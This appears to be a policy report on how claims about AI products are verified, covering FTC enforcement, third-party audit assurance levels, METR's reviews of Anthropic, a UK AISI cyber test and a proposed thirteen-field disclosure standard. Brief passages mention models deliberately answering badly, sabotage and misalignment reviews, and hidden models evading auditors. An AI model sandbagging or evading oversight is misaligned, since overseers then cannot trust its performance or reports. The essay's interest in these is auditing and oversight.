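1. False and misleading claims are already unlawful.
2. Companies must have evidence before they make a claim.
3. Enforcers can demand that evidence.
4. Therefore, claims get checked.

The first premise is true, apart from puffery and trivial errors. The second holds for advertising, but an executive's remark to investors about how much of the company's code AI writes falls mainly under securities law, which imposes no such duty. The third is true, as OpenAI and Anthropic learned in October. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a power to demand evidence leads to a check only when someone uses it. More than a dozen cases a year is a respectable number for one agency, but it is tiny compared with the number of companies that advertise AI.

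Even when the FTC does ask a company for evidence, the public may learn nothing. Its 1984 policy is to request substantiation privately, and it expected that such investigations would "rarely be made public before they are completed". In the 1970s it had publicly demanded substantiation from whole industries at once, but it stopped because this cost a lot and produced few cases. That may have been the right decision for an enforcement agency, but it means buyers can't tell a claim the FTC has examined and accepted from one it has never looked at.

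Enforcement also moves more slowly than the products change. Workado had stopped making the 98% claim 14 months before the order became final. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023 and, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, requested all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of the company's products. Claims Journal (2025) described that investigation as still under way in September 2025, by which time OpenAI had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A finding about the 2023 claims would still be useful, but it would come too late to help anyone choose a model.

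Because most cases settle, courts have said little about how much evidence an AI claim needs. For example, Presto settled, so no judge has ruled on whether a company can leave out workers abroad when it calculates a "non-intervention" rate. The prosecution of Nate's founder may produce a ruling, but he is accused of claiming automation that hardly existed. A verdict on that won't help much in judging a company whose product works but who chose a denominator that makes its performance look better.

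The complaint that large developers are seldom the target is weaker than it was a year ago. The National Advertising Division had already examined Google's Gemini video and Microsoft's Copilot claims, though it can only recommend changes. The FTC's new investigation carries more force, but it grew out of safety incidents, and nothing public suggests that the FTC is testing figures for hours saved or tasks completed. The investigation also shows the drawback of relying on an agency's discretion, because outsiders cannot tell whether the FTC picks its targets by the quality of their evidence. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, though any company under investigation might say so.

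Defenders of existing law reply that its main effect comes before anyone sues, because a company that knows the rule keeps a file of evidence and drops the claims it can't support. This surely happens, and because nobody sees the dropped claims, a count of cases understates what the law achieves. But the size of the penalties is a reason to doubt how strong this effect is. Suppose that a false claim earns a company $1 million and that regulators catch one such claim in twenty. A penalty the size of Delphia's then has an expected cost of $11,250, and the penalty would have to exceed $20 million before the company could expect to lose money by lying. Prison is a stronger deterrent, and a founder who has read about Kubient may well decide against inventing results. Deterrence is therefore probably strongest against outright fabrication and weakest against the choice of a flattering test or definition,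 which is far more common in large companies' claims.

Private suits can cost more. The median settlement of a securities class action was $18 million in the first half of 2026, according to NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026). But 65 of the 105 suits of all kinds that ended in those six months were dismissed. US law generally bars these plaintiffs from demanding a company's documents until a judge has decided that the suit can go ahead. They have to describe the falsehood convincingly without those documents, so they depend on former employees, short sellers and reporters. They also need the share price to have fallen, so a false claim that nobody has exposed rarely leads to a suit.

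That leaves competitors, who understand the technology, can afford to test a rival's product and lose sales to false claims. They can sue over false advertising or complain to the National Advertising Division, but so far they seem to have made few complaints to the division. National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) notes that the division opened all of its AI cases itself. One concerned a baby monitor advertised as "AI-Powered". The maker's internal tests put its accuracy at about 78% for crying and 89% for laughter, and it worked only at certain distances with the baby in view. The division accepted "AI-Powered" because the monitor contained an AI chip, but recommended that the maker disclose the limits clearly. A rival could have found these limits by testing one monitor with a recording of a crying baby. Perhaps rivals don't complain because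 they advertise in the same way, and a vendor that publishes its own "resolution rate" has little to gain from a ruling on what counts as resolved.

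## Independent audits: access, independence and levels of assurance

Regulators and reporters usually act only when something looks wrong, but a company can let an independent party *audit* its non-public records before anyone accuses it of wrongdoing. People also use the word "audit" for much weaker checks, and a reader can judge these by asking which lies they would detect.

### Which lies each check would catch

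The simplest check is to test the product that customers use. Privileged access gives a tester something that customers don't get, such as an unreleased version or one with its safety filters off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. With *black-box* access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *White-box* access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Outside-the-box* access covers everything around the model, including training data, logs and internal documents, and is the kind that an audit of a company's records mainly needs.

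Here is how the checks would do against some lies a company might tell about a support bot:

| The lie | Testing the public product | Testing with privileged access | Auditing the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot can process refunds | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The published score belongs to the version on sale | Often caught after release | Caught before release | Caught |
| The company ran the test once (it ran it 20 times and published the best score) | A rerun gives a hint | A rerun gives a hint | Caught, if the company kept the other results |
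| No people write the replies | Slow replies give a hint | Rarely caught | Caught from payroll and contractors' invoices |
| The bot resolves 80% of all queries (half never reached it) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The company's logs are accurate | Missed | Missed | Caught only by comparison with someone else's records |

Privileged access mostly helps with questions about what a system can do. A tester who can turn off the filters learns how dangerous the model would be if they failed, and one who can read the model's reasoning may notice that it is deliberately answering badly. But an auditor would have needed records such as the call centre's invoices, rather than white-box access to Nate's software, to find out how many orders the call centre handled.

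Outsiders have achieved a lot with public access alone. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested commercial face-analysis software. Three companies named in an earlier test had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while two companies left out of that test did much worse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report led by Miles Brundage, dealt with claims that public tests can't settle and recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, looked at audits in other industries and concluded that audits alone would not make AI companies accountable, and that outside auditors would also need institutions to secure their access and supervise their work.

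### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a detailed plan for such institutions. It covers safety and security claims by companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, such as claims about misuse, unintended behaviour or model theft. It doesn't cover automation rates or hours saved, or companies that only build products on other developers' models. Several of its 48 contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from more demand for it.

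The plan's main idea is the *assurance level*, which is how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor saw and what it accepted without checking. The costs are the paper's own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states |
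| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; training data; records of computing use; any process or employee | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
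| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | That nobody has an unknown way of evading the checks |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could state that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Level 2 is the lowest level that should catch a company publishing only its favourable test results, but it could still miss sophisticated fraud or a model kept secret from the auditor.

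In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice, because most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first level 1 audits. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable AI, too few to audit every willing company in depth at once.

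Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor at those levels has to know that the company has left nothing out, which is much harder than checking what the company provides. An employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature the day after an inspection. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would have to account for nearly all the company's computing power without learning secrets the company can reasonably protect. The paper suggested that if serious investment began soon, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Those dates look optimistic, because some of the necessary techniques had worked only on small models.

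### Payment, secrecy and stale results

Companies usually pay their own auditors, who therefore have a reason to keep them happy. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the audit's result, keep consulting separate from auditing, and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company. They accept that these rules aren't enough, because auditors would still want to be hired again.

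Auditors in other fields generally try not to get more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and the paper says the limit may have to be higher for AI.

A better remedy is for someone else to pay, as the plan requires from level 3 upwards. Insurers could do it, or a regulator could run a fund that all developers pay into. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar idea in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned pollution auditors at random to some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid the auditors from a common pool and spot-checked their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment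 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. According to the paper, auditors can work on the company's premises or devices and divide the most sensitive material among themselves so that nobody sees all of it. Companies already show comparable secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, so this worry justifies precautions but is a poor reason to refuse an audit. Under the plan, auditors should hold it against a company if it refuses access without good reason. Secrecy may still leave the public with the auditor's conclusion but not the evidence, so that people have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

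An audit can also be out of date by the time it is published, because the company has since changed the model. Under the plan, each conclusion would name the version and settings it depends on, and would lapse when these change materially. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year and each major release separately, while software monitors the live service continuously. But the field has not agreed on which changes are material. Certificates would expire within a week if every small update counted, and would stay valid too long if companies decided for themselves.

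The hardest objection to answer is that a certificate can replace judgement. Buyers who see one may stop asking questions, and companies learn to satisfy the checklist. Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. It would set standards, have a second auditor repeat some audits, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. But the accounting board's inspections have repeatedly found box-ticking among the auditors it supervises, so an overseer can apparently detect the problem without fixing it. Printing the assurance level and the exclusions on the certificate may do as much good, because a buyer who reads "level 1, one system, three weeks" can see how much remains to be checked.

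### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 had very different terms. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, on five tasks, with ten business days of black-box access. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text. The evaluation was meant to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, not to verify that Anthropic had kept to its own safety thresholds.

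In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's internal account of the risk that its models might act against their users' or makers' intentions. The reviewers relied solely on that document, which lets reviewers catch bad reasoning but not false facts. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a right of veto still weakens the reviews that are published, because readers can't tell how many others a company has blocked.

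Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that METR would publish its results. METR's access looks deeper than level 1, but an audit's level also depends on its length and on how much the auditor verifies directly.

The next reviews appeared on 5 November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, since a reviewer worried about losing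 access would have found it easier to agree. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that in October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said that they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said it was his job to talk to METR. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting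 safety above the company's near-term interests.

### A government test of OpenAI's own rating

Government institutes don't depend on a developer's fees. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability under the company's own safety framework (Kovacs, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026). OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

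The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating for both models.

The institute's test falls somewhat short of confirming the "Critical" rating. It used one simulated network with nobody defending it, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, whereas OpenAI's definition refers to many real systems or to hardened targets. The models also ran with their safeguards off, so the test provides no evidence about how well those safeguards work for the public. Still, outside confirmation is useful because OpenAI had reasons to err in both directions. A "Critical"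 rating commits the company to expensive precautions, but it also advertises a very capable model.

### What UL's and BSI's marks certify

Companies can also buy verification to use in their marketing. UL Solutions, the safety-testing company whose mark appears on many electrical goods, sells a service called *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification*. It scores a product out of 100, mainly on how well the maker describes its data, the system's architecture and users' consent. A score above 50 earns a rating from Silver to Diamond. The rating measures disclosure, so a support bot that solved one query in ten could in principle earn a Diamond if its maker documented it thoroughly. Lenovo's Diamond, the first for a maker of AI PCs, is evidence of good documentation but doesn't show how well its AI works.

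The British standards body BSI offers services that come closer to checking performance. Its "Confirmation Letter" states that BSI has tested a company's models against measures of performance, robustness and fairness (BSI, 2025). BSI also offers to verify the performance indicators that a company reports, which could include a resolution rate. A buyer who receives such a letter should check which version was tested, where the test data came from and who chose the measures. If the vendor chose all three, the tests may have been easy to pass.

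In its brochure, BSI promises investors "audited performance data instead of founder hype". It also claims that verified, explainable AI models are three times as likely to receive patent approval, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Even if the figure is right, the reason may be that companies that pay for verification also have better patent lawyers.

### Auditing an automation or productivity claim

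Auditing an automation claim would require different evidence than auditing safety. Suppose a shopping service says that software completed 90% of last month's 100,000 orders with no human step. The auditor first has to settle what counts as a human step. An auditor who accepted Presto's definition could have checked every number in its "non-intervention" rate and still not known how often people intervened, because the definition left out the workers abroad.

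The auditor then has to check whether the log contains every order, a smaller version of the problem that makes level 3 so hard. Outside records help with this check. For example, if the payment processor recorded 120,000 purchases and people handled all of the 20,000 missing from the log, the true rate is 75%.

Next, the auditor could draw 200 of the supposedly automated orders at random and trace each one through the original system records. If people had secretly helped with 2% of such orders, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The company must not choose the sample or learn in advance which orders are in it.

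Contractors' invoices provide a separate check. At five minutes each by hand, the other 10,000 orders account for about 833 hours of work, so the company would need to explain invoices for 8,000 hours. If it replies that the contractors were labelling data, the auditor should ask to see that work. The auditor could also visit the call centre unannounced, or count the orders that stall when the company blocks the contractors' access for a day.

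The auditor doesn't need access to the model's weights for any of this. An accounting firm could do much of it with skills it already has. It could also check a claim that AI has replaced jobs, since much of the evidence is again in payroll and workload records.

A claim about hours saved is harder to audit because ordinary company records contain no comparison group. If the company ran a trial, the auditor can check whether it assigned people at random and whether it left out of the results anyone who stopped using the tool. If it ran no trial, the auditor has to run one or report that the claim lacks adequate support.

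METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is the closest real example of this kind of audit, and it shows the limits of access. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it. Access makes it harder for a company to lie, but auditors still can't make a comparison if the company never had a comparison group.

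Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Companies would have less excuse for redactions in audits of most deployment claims, because auditors could publish how many orders they sampled and how many needed a person without helping anyone train a better model.

### Proof that a model earned its score

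Cryptography might one day do part of an auditor's work for some claims. Suppose a developer says its model correctly answered 435 of 500 secret questions (87%), and outsiders want to confirm this without seeing the model.

The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing a single weight would change the code, so the developer can't swap in another model later. The tester hands over the questions only after this step, because a developer that saw them earlier could train a model on them before committing to it. The developer then runs the model and produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical certificate that the committed model gave answers scoring 435 out of 500. Anyone can check the certificate, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

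Generating such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and Brundage and colleagues write that the method needs to become more efficient before it is practical at scale.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A *secure enclave* is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the owner can't read or alter while a program runs. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and the hardware signs a statement of what it ran and the resulting score. Neither side sees the other's secrets. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips, using small models that were not in commercial use. Everyone has to trust that Nvidia designed the chip properly and that nobody has found a way to tamper with it.

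Either method could prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 dispute, in which the model that scored well was not the one Meta released. But customers would benefit only if there were also proof of which model was running on the computers that serve them. The commitment would have to include the prompts and the harness too.

Even then, a developer could certify 20 variants and publish only the best certificate. It might have trained the model on questions very similar to those in the test, and the test might have little to do with a customer's work. Cryptography also can't confirm that a company's records match what happened outside the computer. A shopping service could prove that it had correctly calculated a 93% automation rate from its order log, but the claim would still be false if nobody had logged the work done in the call centre.

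## What a disclosure standard would have to require

Nobody can audit an automation rate without knowing what the company counted as automation. Many disputes over AI companies' claims would have ended sooner if the company had published a few such facts with the figure. A *disclosure standard* is a fixed list of facts that must accompany a type of claim. No general standard exists yet for deployment claims, but medicine, securities regulation and AI safety testing each have lists that cover some of what one would need.

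### Lists that already exist

Medical journals have the most experience with disclosure standards. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, dates from 1996. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for trials of AI systems, known as CONSORT-AI. Under these items, researchers should report the version of the algorithm, the rules for including input data, the part people played in handling those data, and an analysis of the system's errors. About 100 people rated the proposed items in a survey, and each item then needed 80% of the votes at a final meeting to be included.

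DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when doctors first use a system with real patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes it as focused mainly on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for a larger trial. Most deployment claims come from a similar stage, when the product is in use but nobody has run a trial. A third list, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), covers models that estimate whether a patient has a condition or will develop one. Studies of such models often left out basic facts such as the target population, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*. Workado made a similar mistake when it advertised a score for academic text to people who write marketing copy.

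The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (Federal Register, 2020) covers the figures companies use to describe their business, such as daily active users. The SEC generally expects a company to define each metric, show how it is calculated, and explain why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing what changed, why, and the effects, and may need to recalculate earlier figures. The published metrics also shouldn't differ materially from the ones managers use to run the company.

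The guidance covers the part of a company's filings where managers discuss its results, so it doesn't apply to a product page or a start-up like Nate. It also doesn't guarantee clear definitions. Presto gave investors its misleading "non-intervention" rate more than two years after the guidance took effect.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a standard for AI developers' own announcements. It is designed for reports on how much misusable knowledge of chemistry and biology a model has. Under STREAM, a developer gives the exact model version, the number of runs, a human baseline and a sample question, and states which safety measures were active and what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Few advertisements do anything like this, but it would be easy. For example, a vendor could promise to withdraw its claimed resolution rate if more than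 30% of customers came back within a week. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a bad test could get full marks if the developer described it thoroughly.

### Thirteen fields

The table is based on these lists and on how real claims have failed. No standards body has adopted it. The last column gives the closest published model for each field.

| Field | Question it answers | Error it prevents | Closest model |
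|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What should a reader conclude from the figure? | Reading "Resolve 50%" as an average when it might be a best case | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| System | Which version, prompt and tools produced the figure, and can customers get them? | Crediting the released Llama 4 with the experimental version's rank | CONSORT-AI, STREAM |
| Cases | Which tasks and customers did the company include or leave out? | Applying a score for academic text to marketing copy | CONSORT-AI |
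| People | What did staff and contractors do before, during and after? | Overlooking Presto's workers abroad | CONSORT-AI |
| Metric | What counts as a success? | Counting a customer who gave up as helped | SEC guidance |
| Counts | How many successes were there, out of how many cases? | Taking 80% of 5,000 queries for 80% of 10,000 | SEC guidance |
| Attempts | How many runs or variants did the company try? | Judging a robot by its best take | STREAM |
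| Baseline | What is the comparison, and does it count the same events? | Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with a national figure that includes milder ones | STREAM |
| Failures | What went wrong, and how badly? | Missing the badly served customers behind a good average | CONSORT-AI |
| Period and changes | Which dates does the figure cover, and has the definition changed? | Mistaking a switch from net to gross revenue for growth | SEC guidance |
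| Internal use | Do managers rely on the same figure? | Believing a rate that the company's own dashboard contradicts | SEC guidance |
| Measurer | Who measured, who paid, and who could block publication? | Taking a company's own result for an independent one | Evaluation Cards (who reported the score) |
| Records | Which logs exist, and how long will the company keep them? | Finding out too late that nobody can check the claim | The FTC's order against Workado |

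A company willing to lie can fill in all 13 fields falsely, but the form makes it harder to mislead people without lying. Under a heading for contractors' work, Presto would have had to mention its workers in the Philippines or make a false statement that an enforcer could disprove with payroll records.

### The support bot's claim, rewritten

The vendor that advertised "resolves 80% of queries" might fill in most of the fields as follows. Figures not in the original example are invented, and the statements in italics still need an outside check.

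> In May 2026, version 4 of our bot answered billing and delivery questions by chat for one retailer. *Of our 40 customers, this retailer had the best results*. It received *10,000 queries* and sent the 5,000 easiest to the bot. The bot closed 4,000 without a transfer, and *no person edited its replies*. Within seven days, *1,000 of those 4,000 customers wrote again* (25%), compared with 22% of customers served by staff. We reread 200 closed chats and found *a wrong answer in 12*. The retailer counted the queries from its own logs, which it will keep for two years. We haven't changed our definition of "closed" since 2025.

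The retailer can confirm the 10,000 queries and the 1,000 returns, because it holds the logs and has no obvious reason to favor the vendor. Checking that nobody edited the replies would require the vendor's system records and contractors' invoices. An outsider should also reread a random sample of chats, since the vendor graded its own bot's answers. From 12 errors in a sample of 200 chats, the outsider would estimate about 240 errors in the 4,000, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 400.

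The disclosure also shows how weak the claim was. The vendor picked its best customer out of 40, and the median customer's rate would have been a better figure to publish. The comparison with staff is rough too, because staff got the harder questions.

### Whether reporting rules improve reporting

The evidence from medicine is mildly encouraging. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials of AI systems published after the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. The median trial met 90% of the checklist, including the items that apply to all trials. But only 20% of the trials stated the version of the algorithm, and 42% stated whether others could access the system or its code.

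Trials whose reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI met a median of 96% of the items, compared with 84% for those that mentioned no guideline. Careful researchers are probably more likely both to use a checklist and to describe their work fully, so the gap may overstate the checklist's effect. Journals that required the older, general CONSORT checklist also did better than those that didn't (92% against 82%), but that gap may be overstated for the same reason. Only two of the 52 journals required CONSORT-AI itself, and each had published at most two of the trials, too few to show whether a mandate works. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors* describes the improvement from journals' endorsement of CONSORT as modest.

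Reporting looks much worse in trials of generative AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports, nearly all on large language models. Only 23% fully reported the AI's version, 34% how people interacted with it, and 36.5% its errors. None explained how the researchers dealt with poor-quality input, and only nine cited CONSORT-AI.

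The earlier review, by Martindale and colleagues, found that 97% of trials complied with the item on interaction between people and AI. Reporting may have got worse since then, but the two reviews also used different scoring rules. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply to a trial. Ko and colleagues excluded such items and gave credit only when a report answered all of an item's sub-questions. A disclosure standard for companies would need to specify its own scoring rule. Otherwise, a vendor could advertise "97% compliance" by choosing a lenient rule.

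A list can also go out of date. CONSORT-AI predates the common use of chatbots in medicine, and it doesn't include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the settings that control the model's answers. Researchers could follow it perfectly and still leave out details needed to repeat the trial.

STREAM has less of a track record. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the results can't show whether the standard improved anything. For 16 of the criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, but no report met any of the other seven. For example, no developer gave a sample question or said what would prove its conclusion wrong.

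One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one right answer per question. In the harder format that the test's maker, SecureBio, recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so readers had little way of knowing that o3 did better than o1 in the harder format.

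Even specialists can easily get baselines wrong. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's results, Gemini looked roughly as good as the experts or better on all six tests. On the virology test, though, Gemini had answered an easier format than the experts had. They mention this in a note under their chart, but a reader who saw only the chart would probably be too impressed.

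### What the new AI laws leave out

California and New York now require developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model. California's SB 53 (September 2025 text, in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A buyer could not learn from any of these items how often the product works.

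New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same list. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state borrowed California's language for these reports. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

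Both laws ban false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The laws therefore prohibit a developer from lying about whether its model can help someone make a chemical weapon, but not about how many support queries the model resolves.

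New York could in principle go further. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets a new state office consider extra publication requirements that promote "safety and transparency", and an official might read "transparency" broadly enough to include performance figures. But the office has to stay within the Act's purpose, and nearly everything else in the Act concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer would have a strong argument against that reading.

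Of the three states with such laws, only Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits will test compliance with the safety law, so they won't cover productivity claims either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the memo *AI Audits*, the code includes a "Model Report" with independent outside evaluations and security reviews. Signatories also document their models for regulators and companies that build on them. This is useful to a business choosing a model, but the code covers documentation, copyright and severe risks, and doesn't require developers to back up the figures in their advertisements.

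Ordinary performance claims fall under advertising and securities laws, which can penalize a company for a misleading figure but seldom require the company to publish its evidence. NHTSA's crash-reporting order does require disclosure from one industry, automated driving, but it doesn't cover the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

### What to publish and what to hold for an auditor

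Companies will object that the fields expose trade secrets. Nate allegedly gave this reason for hiding its automation rate, but the objection is sometimes valid. A competitor can infer how big a customer is from the number of queries a bot handles, and can work out part of the vendor's costs from the contractors' hours.

Most of the fields are much less sensitive. A competitor can't build a better bot from knowing that "closed" means "no transfer to staff", or that the vendor tested 12 variants. The public should see the definitions, the denominator, the human role and the number of attempts, with totals rounded where exact numbers would reveal confidential information. Logs, customers' names and test questions can go to an auditor, whose statement should give the assurance level. McCaslin and colleagues propose something similar for dangerous details. The developer would show these to an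 independent body, and the public report would include that body's statement instead.

Under SB 53's sensible redaction rule, a developer can black out trade secrets in its published documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the originals for five years. A standard for deployment claims would also need a few fields that nobody can redact. Otherwise, companies might black them out, as Tesla does with the narratives in its crash reports.

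### Before the results or after

A company that chooses what to publish after seeing its results can pick its best month, just as a developer can publish the score of its luckiest model variant. Listing the period doesn't solve this, because readers can't tell whether the company chose "May 2026" before or after seeing the results.

The simplest remedy for recurring figures is for the vendor to commit to publishing the same rate every quarter, good or bad. Before a trial measuring hours saved, the vendor could register the participants, the metric and the planned analysis, as medical researchers do. A developer can't announce a surprising proof in advance, so it should publish the number of attempts afterwards, including those on problems it failed to solve.

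Fixing the metric in advance makes it easier to game. If every vendor has to publish the share of customers who return within seven days, a bot could tell customers to wait a week before writing again, and the rate would improve while the service got worse. Requiring more fields helps somewhat, because the vendor would then also have to hide its failures in the 200 reread chats. The standard's owners could also let auditors pick an extra measure at random each year. Neither step would stop all gaming, but companies already choose flattering metrics without a standard. With a shared metric, outsiders can at least learn its weaknesses and compare vendors.

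### Which companies and claims to cover

Supporters of a voluntary standard can argue that buyers will penalize vendors that don't publish their results. Suppose ten vendors have true resolution rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, at 55%. The five vendors above 55% then publish their rates. The average of the silent vendors falls to 30%, so those at 40% and 50% publish too, and the process continues until only the worst vendor is silent.

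The argument depends on buyers noticing what a company leaves out and being able to trust and compare what it discloses. Medical researchers are better trained to do this than most software buyers, and CONSORT-AI's uptake was still poor. A compulsory rule for companies that choose to make a claim therefore seems better. US advertisers already need evidence before they make an objective claim, so the main new duty would be to publish a summary of that evidence. On the related question of safety rules, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

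Requiring all thirteen fields for every advertisement would be excessive, so the rule needs a threshold. The state laws' thresholds for computing power and revenue would have exempted Nate, Presto and Workado, which were all small companies, so the requirement should depend on the claim instead. A claim that includes a figure, or an absolute such as "fully autonomous", could require a short form covering the system, what people do, the counts and who did the measuring. The full list would apply when a company uses the claim to raise money or persuade a regulator, or when a failure could injure someone. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a stricter rule for critical uses such as healthcare, where developers would have to state before deployment which claims their evaluations support and why.

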